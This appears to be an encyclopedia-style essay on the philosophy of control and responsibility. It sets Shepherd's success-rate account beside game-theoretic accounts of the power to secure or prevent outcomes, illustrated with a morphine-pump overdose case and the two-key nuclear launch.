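# Control over outcomes, by individuals and by groups, and its relation to responsibility

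## What it means to ask who controlled an outcome

Moral philosophers and philosophers of action ask what it takes for an agent to control an outcome, and how that differs from being responsible for it. Lawyers, engineers and regulators face the same problem whenever something goes wrong and several people, a company or a machine had a part in it. An outcome is any state of affairs that may result from what agents do or fail to do, such as a broken vase, a closed factory or a patient with too much morphine in his blood. Control is harder to define. Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, complained that no general account of it existed, and that philosophers working on other topics described only some qualified kind in passing, such as managerial, executive or guidance control.

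In a made-up case, a nurse on a hospital ward connects a patient to an infusion pump to give the prescribed two milligrams of morphine an hour. She picks morphine from the pump's menu, types in the dose, checks the screen against the chart and presses start. Everything she can see is right. But the day before, a technician updating the menu entered the wrong strength for morphine and skipped the second check that the hospital requires. The pump's software uses that entry to calculate the flow rate. The fluid in the bag is ten times as strong as the menu entry, so the patient gets twenty milligrams in the first hour. A pharmacist down the corridor can stop any pump on the ward from her console, but she happens not to look at this one.

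Asking who controlled an outcome is different from asking who caused it, who could have stopped it, or who is to blame for it. In ordinary life these questions usually have the same answer, so they are easy to confuse, but in the overdose case the answers differ. The nurse caused the overdose in the plainest sense, because she pressed start and the drug ran in. Outcomes usually have many causes, and the technician's actions a day earlier were another. Once the nurse had moved on to the next bed, the pharmacist could have stopped the overdose with one click. Arguably no person controlled it, since the nurse was aiming at a different dose, the technician wasn't aiming at any dose, and the pharmacist was looking elsewhere. If anything held the flow at twenty milligrams an hour, it was the pump. Most people would blame the technician.

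### Causing, influencing and controlling

An agent is something that can form an aim and act on it. Shepherd holds that anything unable to exercise any control is not an agent, and so cannot act intentionally or responsibly. Adult human beings are clearly agents, but it is harder to say whether companies and machines are.

An agent causes an outcome when something she does is part of why it came about. If a failure to act is just an absence, it is hard to see how it could cause anything. One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* attributes to Randolph Clarke and Carolina Sartorio among others, is that an omission can matter to responsibility even if it is not strictly a cause, since the outcome would not have happened if the agent had acted. The overdose, for example, would not have happened if the pharmacist had acted.

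Influence is a looser notion than control. An agent influences an outcome when what she does makes some difference to how it turns out, or to how likely it is. The architect who put the console down the corridor rather than beside the beds influenced what happened on the ward that night, though nobody would say he controlled it.

In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) distinguishes causation from control with two examples, ballistic trajectories and remote control. Someone who throws a stone causes it to land where it does but can't change its path after letting go, whereas someone flying a drone by radio can correct its course throughout the flight.

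A person may cause exactly what they intend without controlling it. Shepherd describes Frankie, a hopeless baseball player with a jerking swing, who has just seen a film about believing in oneself. He shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings hard and hits one. His intention caused the home run, but he was lucky. If the ball had come in slightly faster, or an inch higher, he would probably have missed. Shepherd denies that the home run was an exercise of control, though he grants that the blind swing was one to some small degree.

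An agent has control over an outcome when the agent can settle, at least to some degree, whether or how it comes about. This definition is deliberately loose because the main accounts of control disagree about what it is to settle an outcome. Some distinctions apply on any of these accounts.

A person can have control without exercising it. The pharmacist had control over whether the pump kept running but never exercised it. In Shepherd's terms, how much control someone exercises depends on how closely her behaviour on this occasion follows the plan in her intention, provided the match isn't a fluke, while how much she possesses depends on how often she would succeed across many slightly different occasions. A good basketball player who misses an easy shot still had plenty of control, but exercised less of it on that throw.

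Control can also come in degrees. Shepherd imagines Bill throwing darts at a bullseye in a hundred different circumstances. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch 46 times and within five inches 82 times. How much control he has depends partly on how close is close enough. Other questions about control have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the pharmacist had a button that would halt the pump whatever anyone else did. When one person tells an inquiry that a hospital had "little control" over its pumps and another insists that it had full control, they may be answering different questions.

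A drunk driver who can no longer steer properly lacks direct control over the car, but Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) point out in *Artificial agents* that he still has indirect control over the accident, because he could have prevented it earlier, while he was sober. Indirect control can also work through other people. In their example, a saboteur who tampers with someone else's car may well bear responsibility for the crash, though another person is driving. Whatever control the technician had over the morphine was also indirect, since it worked through a menu and then through the nurse.

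### What "responsible" can mean

In *Responsibility*, Tognazzini (2013) imagines knocking over an expensive vase at a friend's party. The friend comes back from the kitchen and angrily asks who is responsible. He could truthfully give a causal explanation (the vase broke because it hit the floor, and it hit the floor because he bumped it), but the friend probably wants to know whose fault it was, and perhaps who will pay.

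Causal responsibility is the least demanding of these notions, and it applies to things as well as people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a faulty gasket, which can be responsible for a car breaking down even though nobody resents it. When the cause is a person, causal responsibility still doesn't settle whether she is at fault. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect has still caused it.

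Blameworthiness means being a fitting target of blame, such as resentment or a rebuke, for an action or an outcome. Legal liability is separate, and Tognazzini describes it as having something assigned to you that the state can force you to remedy. A court might order the hospital to compensate the patient whether or not anyone on its board deserves blame.

A person is answerable for something if others may properly ask her to explain and justify it, whether or not she was at fault. This is the useful core of the several technical senses philosophers give the term, and it is easy to confuse with blameworthiness. The nurse is answerable for the infusion, so the patient's family may ask her what she did and why. She has a good answer, but it would still be wrong of her to shrug off the question.

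The responsibility discussed so far concerns what has already happened. People also have forward-looking responsibilities, or duties, which they commonly divide, as when a doctor is responsible for prescribing the right drug and the patient for taking it correctly. According to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, once the time for meeting a duty has passed, the person who had it becomes open to praise or blame. The technician had a duty to run the second check, and he is to blame now because he didn't.

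But the connection is not strict, because forward-looking responsibility can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. Writers on groups often mean this kind when they speak of remedial responsibility, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005). Remedial responsibility is an expectation that an agent will repair a harm and keep it from happening again. Somebody has to correct the pump's menu before the next patient arrives, and that may well be a day-shift colleague who was asleep at home when the overdose happened.

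The same distinction applies to the pharmacist. She could have stopped the infusion from her console, but she did not know about the error, so it is hard to fault her for not stopping it unless watching that screen was part of her job.

### When someone is to blame

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list three conditions that an agent must meet to be blameworthy for failing in an obligation. She must be a moral agent, able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. She must have had causal control over the action or its consequence. And she must have known, or at least should have known, that what she was doing was wrong or would have unacceptable consequences. They add that philosophers widely agree on these conditions but often disagree about how to interpret each one. Several philosophers, including Alfred Mele and Neil Levy, treat the knowledge condition as part of the control condition, according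 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*.

An agent has "causal control", as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define it, if she performed the action or caused the consequence. By this thin definition, the nurse had causal control over the overdose and Frankie had it over his home run, although in ordinary speech neither was in control of what happened. Much of the dispute over control and responsibility is about how much more than causal control an agent must have to deserve blame.

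"Knowledge" is a loose label too, since true belief seems to be enough to meet this condition for responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) reproduces a case by Gideon Rosen in which a man buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic, and kills his wife with it. He had no good grounds for believing that the powder was poison, so he did not strictly know it, but he is no less to blame.

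Ignorance excuses only some of the time. Suppose John presses a wall button, thinking it is a light switch, and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. If the mistake was innocent, he has an excuse. If he works at the gym and threw away the operating booklet unread, most philosophers would say that he is to blame for the injury because he is to blame for his ignorance. Michael Zimmerman pointed out that throwing away the booklet is itself an act. If blame always requires awareness of wrongdoing, John must have known he was doing wrong when he threw it away, or his blame must come from some still earlier act. Tracing blame back in this way makes much everyday blame look unfounded. The technician would also escape blame if he skipped the check out of unthinking habit and no earlier, knowing lapse lay behind the habit. Zimmerman's opponents find this far too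 lenient, because nobody should be able to avoid blame just by not thinking about what he is doing. A babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and feeds her the wrong food seems blameworthy even though the allergy never crossed his mind that evening.

Someone may look blameworthy at first and turn out not to be. Philosophers usually sort the reasons for this under three names.

- A justification is an obligation that overrides the one the agent failed to meet. A man who breaks a promise to help a friend move, because his mother needs urgent care, has done nothing wrong.
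- An excuse leaves the wrong standing but removes the blame, because of something about the situation, such as coercion, dizziness or innocent ignorance. The nurse has an excuse, because she gave the wrong dose and had no way of telling.
- An exemption applies to agents who lack the capacity that blame presupposes. A toddler who wanders onto the ward and presses a button on a pump is exempt.

The last two are easy to confuse. P. F. Strawson, whose 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" shaped most later work on blame, explained the difference by what others can demand of a person. An excuse shows that the nurse did not disregard the patient, and everyone still expects her to take care. Nobody can reasonably demand that of the toddler.

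A justification or an exemption usually closes the matter, but an excuse often sends the inquiry back to an earlier point or across to another person. The nurse's excuse leads to the menu, and the menu to the technician. He is a moral agent, his entry caused the error, and he should have known that skipping the check was dangerous, so he meets all three conditions unless he has some excuse of his own. (Had a kink in the line stopped the drug from running, he would have behaved just as badly and hurt no one. Whether that should make him less blameworthy is a question about what philosophers call moral luck.)

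### Three accounts of control

On one account, an agent controls an outcome to the degree that she can reliably bring about what she intends. The nurse had good control over whether the patient received morphine but almost none over how much, because with that menu every attempt would have delivered ten times the dose she intended.

On a second account, control is power: an agent controls an outcome if some course of action open to her would secure or prevent it, whatever anyone else did. On this account, the pharmacist is the central figure in the case, and her intentions hardly matter.

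On the third account, which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed, an agent controls an action when it comes from a process that is the agent's own and responds to reasons. The nurse's care at the bedside meets this condition because she would have stopped if the screen had shown a wrong figure, whereas the pump would have kept delivering twenty milligrams an hour however badly the patient was doing.

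## Control as reliably getting what one intends

Frankie, the baseball player, hit a home run with his eyes shut, as he intended, and his intention caused it. If control is a matter of success, we need to explain why this doesn't count as control. Shepherd's answer is that Frankie could not have done it again.

Success here means that what a person does matches the plan in her intention. In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) borrows from the philosopher Myles Brand to describe plans. Brand held that a plan contains actions, an order in which they depend on one another, and one or more goals. The goals matter because two people can take the same steps and succeed at different things. If two bakers follow the same recipe, one because she wants a cake and the other because he wants to find out whether the recipe works, only the first has failed if the cake collapses.

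### The definition and what it excludes

According to Shepherd, someone exercises control to a certain degree, on a particular occasion, when three things are true.

- What she does matches the plan in her intention to at least that degree.
- Doing that well lies within her normal range, which depends on how she would perform across a large and well-chosen set of possible circumstances that includes the actual one.
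- Her behaviour comes about by one of the causal routes that normally produce her successes at that level in those circumstances.

The first clause excludes plain failure but allows partial success. A basketball player may want the ball to drop through the hoop without touching the rim. If it rolls round the rim and falls out, she has come close to her plan, and closer than if it had missed everything.

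The clause about a normal range excludes lucky hits. Suppose Ana and Ben each throw one dart at a small target and hit it. Someone who saw only those two throws could not tell who had more control. But if each made the throw in twenty varied conditions, such as dimmer light, a heavier dart or greater fatigue, Ana would hit the target in 18 and Ben in 2. Ana therefore possesses control over hitting it to degree 0.9, and Ben to degree 0.1. Her hit was an exercise of control, while his was mostly luck, though he did exercise control over getting the dart somewhere on the board if he can usually do that.

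None of the twenty throws has to take place, because control depends on how Ana would do. She might never have picked up a dart before, and Shepherd allows that a first attempt can be fully controlled. Her past record, if she has one, is evidence about the rate. The rate in turn measures something about Ana herself, presumably her eyesight, grip and training, and these give her control.

Luck can also make two attempts by the same person turn out differently. Shepherd imagines Dwight, who makes half of his free throws. Dwight takes two shots that do not differ in any relevant way, and only one goes in. Shepherd holds that Dwight exercised the same control both times, because the difference was noise. Shepherd concludes that the degree of control someone exercises is better given as a range than as an exact figure.

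The clause about causal routes is needed because people can get an outcome they are able to bring about, but in the wrong way. Suppose a good golfer aims for the middle of the fairway and hits a tree, and the ball bounces to where she aimed. She can normally land the ball there, but not by bouncing it off a tree. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and the deviation can come early or late in the chain. In a case from Alfred Mele, a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator, and the intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks it over. In one from Donald Davidson, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of pigs, which trample the victim to death.

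Cases like these have long been a problem for philosophers who say that an action is intentional if an intention causes it "in the right way", because critics ask what the right way is. If the answer is "in a controlled way", an account of control can't use it without being circular. Shepherd defines the right way statistically, as whichever way normally works for this agent in such circumstances. This excludes the problem cases, since trembling hands do not normally knock over the glass the agent has in mind, and pigs seldom bring about the result that a bad shot was meant to achieve.

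This still leaves out how the agent came by the intention, a question Shepherd sets aside. If a hypnotist had planted Ana's intention to throw the dart, her control over hitting the target would still be 0.9.

### Which conditions count

Ben's score of 0.1 depends on which twenty conditions were chosen. Suppose both of his hits came in the only two conditions where he was in his own pub with his own darts. If we instead chose twenty conditions with him in that pub with those darts, and varied only his tiredness and concentration, he might hit the target in 17 of them. His score would then be 0.85. If he made his actual throw in the pub, it belongs to both sets, so the same throw looks like a fluke when we use the first set and controlled when we use the second.

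Shepherd requires only that the agent do well enough across one well-selected set of circumstances. That is fair to Ben, who can hit the target in his pub. But it risks counting everyone as having control, since Frankie too has a perfect record across the set of circumstances in which the ball arrives where his bat happens to be.

One safeguard is to require a large set of circumstances. In the later book, Shepherd counts a set as large enough when adding more circumstances no longer makes a real difference to the result. Size alone doesn't rule out Frankie having control, because a million near-copies of his lucky pitch would yield a million home runs. Shepherd also requires whoever selects the circumstances to proceed roughly as if building an accurate causal model of the agent in the surroundings of interest, and to specify what stays fixed and what varies. This rules Frankie out because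 his swing is unsteady. A fair set has to let it vary as it really does, and then he misses nearly every time, even if the pitch is always the same.

Which other conditions should vary depends on what one wants to know. Shepherd calls the success rate in constant surroundings narrow control, and the rate across varying surroundings wide control. Ben has a good deal of narrow control and little wide control. Another choice is whether to measure success in the presence of fears or desires that tend to get in the way, which Shepherd calls hot control, or without them, which Shepherd calls cold control. Shepherd's example is Nic, who makes 91 percent of his free throws but has missed his last three, and now has to make one in front of a screaming crowd or his team loses. He misses the shot. It would be odd to say that he didn't want it enough; he has less hot control than cold control.

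Shepherd rejects the idea of combining all the well-selected sets and treating the overall success rate as the agent's real level of control. An agent might score 0.8 across one set, 0.7 across another and 0.26 across a third, and an average would hide why she does so badly in the third. He prefers to keep the results for each set, and he accepts that there will sometimes be no clear answer about who has more control.

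With the faulty menu in place, the nurse in the morphine case never delivers the dose she intends. If the menu varies as hospital menus do over a year, she nearly always does. Both results are correct. The first helps to explain why this patient got an overdose, and the second helps the hospital decide whether to trust her with a pump. A lawyer for the technician might cite only the second result to suggest that the nurse was in control that night.

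So a claim that someone had control over an outcome is incomplete without a set of conditions. Some will think this makes control too relative to be useful in an inquiry.

If a lawyer asks whether the nurse could have given the right dose, a careful witness would ask whether he means with the incorrect menu the nurse had or with a correct one. Each question has a definite answer, and it helps the inquiry if the lawyer specifies which one he is asking.

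### Setting goals as well as getting them

Shepherd's measure starts from an intention. He thinks deciding what to do can be treated the same way, as carrying out an intention to decide, but he says little about this. Ana, in the hypnotist example, still seems to lack something, since she has no say in what she aims at. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) include the choice of goals in their definition of control. They write about the fear that people will lose control because of AI, and complain that those who discuss it rarely say what control is. They define being in control as being able to set goals that are plausibly attainable and not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably.

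Each qualification excludes a different kind of case. Nobody can plausibly attain faster-than-light travel. Someone who does not cheat might win the lottery, but not reliably. Humanity reliably gets the sunrise it wants but does not control it, because the sun would come up anyway.

Chin and colleagues distinguish an entity, which sets goals, from the system it uses to achieve them. When an office manager sets the heating to twenty degrees, the manager is the entity, and the thermostat and heater are the system. The thermostat keeps the room at that temperature but did not choose it, so it isn't in control in their sense. Entity and system may overlap, as when a teacher's character helps her get a class to learn.

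They then list four requirements. An entity must be able to set goals and reset them when things change. Goals come in levels, and giving up a lower-level goal is often the way to keep a higher-level one. For example, a tourist who runs into heavy traffic on the way to the airport can try another road, book a later flight, or go home and travel tomorrow. If he insists on the original road, he may miss the whole holiday.

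The system must also run a working control loop, in which it senses the relevant part of its surroundings, decides what to do, acts, and senses again, so that the effects of one action inform the next decision. Suppose the infusion pump adjusts its flow rate this way to stay on target. Nothing in the loop measures the morphine in the patient's blood, so the pump can stay on target and still deliver ten times the intended dose. Chin and colleagues cite Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's theorem that a good regulator needs a model of what it regulates. The pump's model of the fluid was the menu entry, which was wrong.

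A system has requisite variety when it has enough different responses to cope with whatever its surroundings bring. Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, stated the law of requisite variety in 1956. Suppose an office loses heat at one, two, three or four kilowatts, depending on the weather, and its heater has settings of one, two and three. Each rate of loss needs its own setting to cancel it, so on the coldest nights the office cools down however good the thermostat is. Power is only one part of variety, since a thermostat that took readings too rarely would fail in mild weather too. Chin and colleagues add that what matters is what the system will actually do. If the heater had a four-kilowatt setting but the owner had locked it to save fuel, the office would still cool down on the coldest nights.

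The last requirement is alignment, which means that pursuing the lower goals must help achieve the higher ones. If a delivery company pays its drivers a bonus for every parcel they scan at the right address, a driver can scan the parcels and then keep them. He reliably gets what he wants, but the company loses control over its deliveries. Such failures can also happen without dishonesty, as when one manager dismisses staff to cut costs while another hires staff to raise output, and both are serving real goals of the company. There is often a trade-off between alignment and variety. The company can try to prevent these failures with stricter rules, but those rules give a driver fewer ways to respond when a road is closed.

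The loop, the variety and the alignment help explain why a success rate is high or low, which Shepherd's measure doesn't. They don't determine how high it has to be. Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal, so their account also faces the problem of choosing conditions.

### From one person to humanity

Chin and colleagues apply the four requirements to individuals, coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and humanity as a whole. For each requirement at each level, they describe a case where an AI system has undermined or might undermine control, and suggest what people could do about it.

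Chin and colleagues take one of their cases about individuals from randomised trials by Liu and colleagues, in which people practised fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They solved 57 percent of the test problems, against 73 percent for people who had never had the assistant. Chin and colleagues treat this as a loss of variety, but the result covers only how people do once the assistant is gone. With the assistant, the same people might do better than anyone working alone, so whether they have less control over solving fractions depends on whether it matters to them to be able to do it without the assistant. Chin and colleagues more or less accept this. They observe that few people can still light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but that being able to buy matches has made people better at lighting fires.

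Their case of lost variety in a group is Klarna, a payments company that replaced much of its customer service with an AI assistant. By the company's own figures, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, where staff had taken eleven. Service then got much worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company went back to hiring people. The early figures mostly reflected easy queries, and this is the kind of thing that Shepherd feared an average would conceal. (Chin and colleagues count a company as an entity because it behaves as if it had goals, whether or not it is conscious. On their view it can lose control while a member keeps his, as the delivery company did when its driver stole the parcels.)

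Humanity is the hardest group to fit to this account of control, because it has no central authority and nobody sets its goals. The best example of a recognisable control loop is the response to ozone depletion. Scientists found that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, the bans took effect and the layer began to recover. Elsewhere Chin and colleagues infer goals from behaviour. For example, they credit the whole field of mathematics with the goal of discovering mathematical truths. They admit that this is rather subjective. A worse problem is that if observers infer a group's goal from what the group ends up doing, the group can hardly fail to achieve it. The ozone case avoids this problem because governments agreed on the ban before anyone could see whether it would work.

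### Side effects, easy goals and harm nobody aimed at

Whenever a hospital manager cuts the night staff to save money, patients wait longer for pain relief, as she knows they will. Shepherd holds that an event is under an agent's control only if the agent's plan represents it as furthering that plan. The longer waits are not part of the manager's plan, so on this view she does not control them. But the patients would be right to object if she told them that the waits were not under her control.

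Shepherd can answer them by separating the control she exercised from the control she had. She exercised no control over the waits, because she wasn't steering them towards any target. But if she had tried to keep them short, she would have succeeded in most conditions, simply by leaving the rota alone. The patients are complaining about control that she had and did not use. The same test gives a sensible result for side effects that nobody could have foreseen. If the cut also led, through an unlikely chain of events, to a burst pipe, she had little control over that, because trying to prevent burst pipes would not have made her leave the rota alone.

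Goals that are too easy cause more trouble. A hospital that keeps missing its target of no dosing errors could instead aim to record every dosing error within a day, and almost always succeed. Has it gained control? The rule against foregone conclusions does not exclude the new target, since keeping the records takes work. Chin and colleagues say an entity loses control when it gives up at the first failure or swaps a productive goal for one that threatens its higher goals. This explains what went wrong if the hospital still aims to keep its patients from harm. But if a prisoner has taught himself to want only what the guards allow, and has no higher goal left that his new wishes could threaten, the general definition still counts him as in control.

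Naming the goal avoids this problem. Chin and colleagues themselves distinguish being in control in general from being in control of a particular goal, and Shepherd compares dart players of different skill by a goal both can aim for, such as the triple twenty. The prisoner's new wishes don't improve his chances of leaving the building, and the hospital's records don't by themselves bring it any closer to a month without dosing errors. A claim that someone is "in control" is therefore suspect when it names no goal, especially if the person making the claim also chose the goals.

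The pharmacist down the corridor had no goal concerning this patient's pump, but Shepherd's measure looks at attempts she could have made. If her goal were to stop this infusion, she might succeed in 19 conditions out of 20 (the numbers are again invented), failing only when the network is down. But that goal assumes that she knows about the error. If her goal were the broader one of keeping everyone on the ward safe, and she still didn't know about the error, she might succeed in 3, when she happens to look at the right screen and notices that something is wrong.

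Judging whether the console was good enough requires the first figure, while the second matters more to whether she is to blame. Neither figure would be lower if she had been callous. A pharmacist who saw the error and didn't care would have had as much control over the infusion as one who rushed to stop it, because the measure assumes that goal even when the pharmacist lacks it.

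## Control as the power to secure or prevent an outcome

The pharmacist matters most in the morphine case if control is understood as power, an account that game theorists and logicians have worked out in detail. An agent has the power to secure an outcome if she has a strategy that brings it about whatever others do, and the power to prevent it if she has a strategy that rules it out whatever others do. A strategy is a plan for every point at which she might have to act, including points she may never reach.

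### Working backwards through a tree

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) defines a decision mechanism as a tree. At each decision point, every agent picks an action, and the combination of actions determines the next point. (An agent with no say at some point still formally picks an action, but it makes no difference.) Every path ends in an outcome of either Yes or No.

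To find which agents can guarantee which outcomes, we start from the end points and work backward, a method game theorists call backward induction. Let win(a, o) be the set of points from which agent a can guarantee outcome o. Let Next(v, a, d) be the set of points that might follow point v if a takes action d there. We build win(a, o) using two rules.

- Every end point with outcome o belongs to win(a, o).
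- A decision point v belongs to win(a, o) if a has some action d at v such that Next(v, a, d) ⊆ win(a, o). In words, she can do something at v that leads, whatever others do, to a point from which she can still guarantee o.

We apply the second rule until it adds no more points. If the set then contains the root of the tree, a can secure o from the start.

With only two outcomes, preventing one is the same as securing the other, but with three it isn't. Suppose Alice strikes one dish off a menu of soup, fish and pie, and Bob orders one of the two that remain. Bob can prevent any given dish, because he can always order something else. But he can't secure any of them, because Alice may strike it off before he orders.

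### The two-key launch

Naumov and Tao apply the definition to the launch of American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. Only the President can authorise a launch. Two officers at the launch site must then turn their keys at the same moment, and the keys are twelve feet apart, so one officer can't turn both. (In reality a second site must do the same, but this doesn't change the analysis.)

The tree has two decision points. The President decides at *start*, and the officers decide at *keys*. The tree has three end points: *refused* and *unturned*, where there is no launch, and *launched*.

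The set of points from which the President can prevent a launch begins with the end points *refused* and *unturned*. The President has no choice to make at *keys*, and the officers might launch from there, so *keys* stays out. *Start* is in the set because the President can refuse there, which leads to *refused* whatever the officers want. An officer's set is larger because he can withhold his key, which adds *keys*. *Start* is then added too, because both points that can follow it are already in the set.

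None of the three people can secure a launch alone, because for each of them the set never grows beyond the end point *launched*. An officer who turns his key gets a launch only if the other officer turns his, and a President who authorises a launch only gets as far as *keys*.

The same rules apply to groups. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, treat the members of a group as a single player against everyone else. Once the President has given the order, the two officers together can secure a launch. At the start, they can secure one only by acting with the President.

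| Who | From the start | After the President authorises |
|---|---|---|
| President | can prevent, can't secure | can do neither |
| One officer | can prevent, can't secure | can prevent, can't secure |
| Both officers | can prevent, can't secure | can do both |
| All three | can do both | can do both |

So someone can have the power to prevent an outcome without the power to secure it. If one person can prevent a launch, nobody else can secure one alone. Naumov and Tao prove that one agent can never guarantee Yes at a point where another can guarantee No. If they could, each could make the first move of a winning strategy, and both could still win from the next point. This would continue until they reached an end point whose outcome was both Yes and No, which is impossible. Naumov and Tao call an agent a "dictator" at a point where that agent can guarantee either outcome. The two-key tree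 has no dictators, but where there is one, it follows that nobody else can guarantee anything at that point.

The launch also shows that a set of people can have a power that no member has. An earlier paper, *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2018), cites a principle from the logician Marc Pauly that explains where this power comes from. If group C can guarantee φ, group D can guarantee ψ, and they have no members in common, then together they can guarantee both. In symbols, S_C φ ∧ S_D ψ → S_{C∪D}(φ ∧ ψ). One officer can guarantee that the left key turns and the other that the right key turns, so together they can guarantee a launch once the President has authorised it.

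But the definition assumes that outsiders act in the way least favourable to the group and that members coordinate perfectly. By this standard, ten strangers in a railway carriage have the power to overpower the guard. *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* (Ingham and Lovett 2019) describes the problem this causes for republicans, who hold that people are dominated whenever others have an unconstrained ability to frustrate their choices. They also want to say that the people can control their officials, on the ground that citizens might coordinate. But if the possibility of coordinating is enough, countless groups can frustrate anyone's choices, and everyone is dominated. The strangers lack a launch crew's drill, signal and reason to act together, so it seems better to say that they would have the power if they organised themselves.

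### Could have prevented it, or saw to it

In 2018 a four-year-old boy in California accidentally shot his two-year-old cousin, who died. The police arrested her grandfather on two charges, possessing a gun as a convicted felon and endangering a child. Naumov and Tao point out that the charges rest on different relations to an outcome. By possessing the gun, he guaranteed that he was breaking the law. He did nothing that guaranteed the child's death, but he could have prevented it by locking the gun away. They define blameworthiness by the power to prevent: someone is to blame for what happened if she had a strategy that would have ruled it out. (Harry Frankfurt famously denied that blame requires having been able to do otherwise.)

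Logicians have formalized the idea of guaranteeing an outcome by acting. *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* (Belnap 1991) takes "a sees to it that Q" as the standard form for statements about agency. *The Logic of Action*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two conditions for the stricter sense of this phrase. The agent's choice must make Q true whatever happens afterwards, and Q must have been avoidable, meaning that it is false in some course of events still open at the time of the choice. Without the second condition, anyone who made a choice would count as seeing to it that one plus one is two.

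These conditions work for a single choice. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) examines choices made in sequence, using the example of a 2014 clemency petition in Montana from a man serving a hundred years for murder. Under the rules at the time, a board could deny the petition or recommend it, and the Governor could grant it only if the board recommended it.

Suppose the board denies the petition. Nobody could have prevented the man from staying in prison, because a recommendation would only have passed the matter to a Governor who might have refused. But the board saw to it that he stayed there. Suppose instead that the board recommends clemency and the Governor grants it. Either could have prevented the release, but neither guaranteed it alone. So seeing to it that an outcome occurs doesn't imply having been able to prevent it, or the reverse.

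Whether someone could have prevented an outcome also depends on the order of moves. The man's release requires both the board and the Governor to agree. If the board recommends clemency and the Governor then refuses, only the Governor could have prevented the man from staying in prison. If the Governor had to decide first and approved clemency, and the board then refused, only the board could have prevented it.

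When there are several moves, it is harder to say what seeing to something involves. Under one proposal, it depends on the agent's whole plan. A Governor who had privately resolved to refuse would have seen to it that the man stayed in prison, even if the board denied the petition and the Governor never had to act. Shi objects that others often can't observe such plans, and that this convicts people of thoughtcrime. Under another proposal, the agent who sees to an outcome is whoever removes the last chance of things going differently. But a doctor might leave a dangerously ill patient untreated for six days and then give a treatment that is sure to work. She would have removed the last chance of failure, but she would hardly deserve credit for guaranteeing a cure, because the patient might have died on any of the six days.

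Shi's own definition requires that the agent could guarantee the outcome from the beginning, kept that ability throughout, and removed the last alternative. The doctor does not meet this definition because she gave up the ability while she waited. The Governor who grants clemency does not meet it either, because at the beginning the board could still have denied the petition.

The missile case separates the two relations more sharply. Naumov and Tao note that if an enemy attacks and the President refuses to retaliate, none of the three could have guaranteed a strike. On their definition, nobody is responsible for the lack of a strike. This is a responsibility void, an outcome of a collective decision for which no single member is responsible. The President nevertheless saw to it that there was no strike.

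### Knowing which move to make

In 2017 two candidates for a seat on Northumberland County Council in England tied and drew straws to settle the result. Suppose Alice holds a long and a short straw so that Bob can't see which is which, and Bob wins if he pulls the long one. Once Alice has arranged the straws, Bob has a winning move. If the long straw is on the left, pulling the left one guarantees that he wins whatever anyone else does. Since he also has a losing move, the definition makes him a dictator. This can't be right if control is supposed to explain why someone deserves blame, because Bob doesn't know which straw to pull.

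Naumov and Tao (2017) give a harsher example in *Together We Know How to Achieve*. A traveller comes to a fork and learns from a sign that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, but not which is which. She knows that she has a strategy for reaching prosperity, but she doesn't know what it is. In *Doing without action types*, Duijf, Broersen and colleagues would say that she has the causal ability to reach prosperity but lacks the epistemic ability.

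Logicians introduced know-how strategies to capture what she lacks. A know-how strategy prescribes the same action in all situations that the agent can't tell apart. To build this into the tree, we change the second rule. An action now counts only if it leads to a good point from every point where the agent might be, as far as she can tell. Pulling either straw succeeds in one of the two arrangements and fails in the other, so Bob no longer counts as having the power.

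With this change, the pharmacist surprisingly had a know-how strategy for preventing the overdose, which was to stop the pump whether or not anything was wrong. She couldn't tell an overdose from a normal infusion without looking, but stopping the pump would prevent an overdose in either situation. It would also leave a patient in pain whenever nothing was wrong. She didn't know how to prevent an overdose while letting a correct infusion run, which is the outcome a hospital wants someone to control. The definition doesn't account for a strategy's unwanted effects, so anyone who uses it has to include avoiding them in the description of the outcome.

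People can also know how to do something together when none of them knows alone. Suppose a committee of three has to choose between two roads by majority vote, and only Carol has seen the map. Alice and Bob have enough votes to take the right road but don't know which it is. Bob and Carol have the same number of votes, and they can take the right road if Carol tells Bob which it is. One person can also arrange for another to learn what he needs to know. In a coin game from Baier and colleagues, player 3 tries to match a coin, and player 1 decides whether player 3 sees it before choosing. The two can guarantee a match together, though neither can alone, because player 1 can let player 3 see the coin.

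Naumov and Tao add a further rule for agents who will lose track of where they are. Under this rule, an agent need not know how to act at a point where every available action leads somewhere good. For example, suppose a woman takes a strong sleeping pill at home behind a locked door. She will soon be too groggy to know whether she is in her bedroom or on a station platform, where a wrong step could kill her. But she knows now that she will be in the bedroom and that nothing she can do there will hurt her. She therefore knows how to get through the night safely, even though for part of it she won't know that she does. Naumov and Tao include the rule because some real procedures require people to forget, as when a judge tells a jury to ignore a witness.

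### The chance of casting the deciding vote

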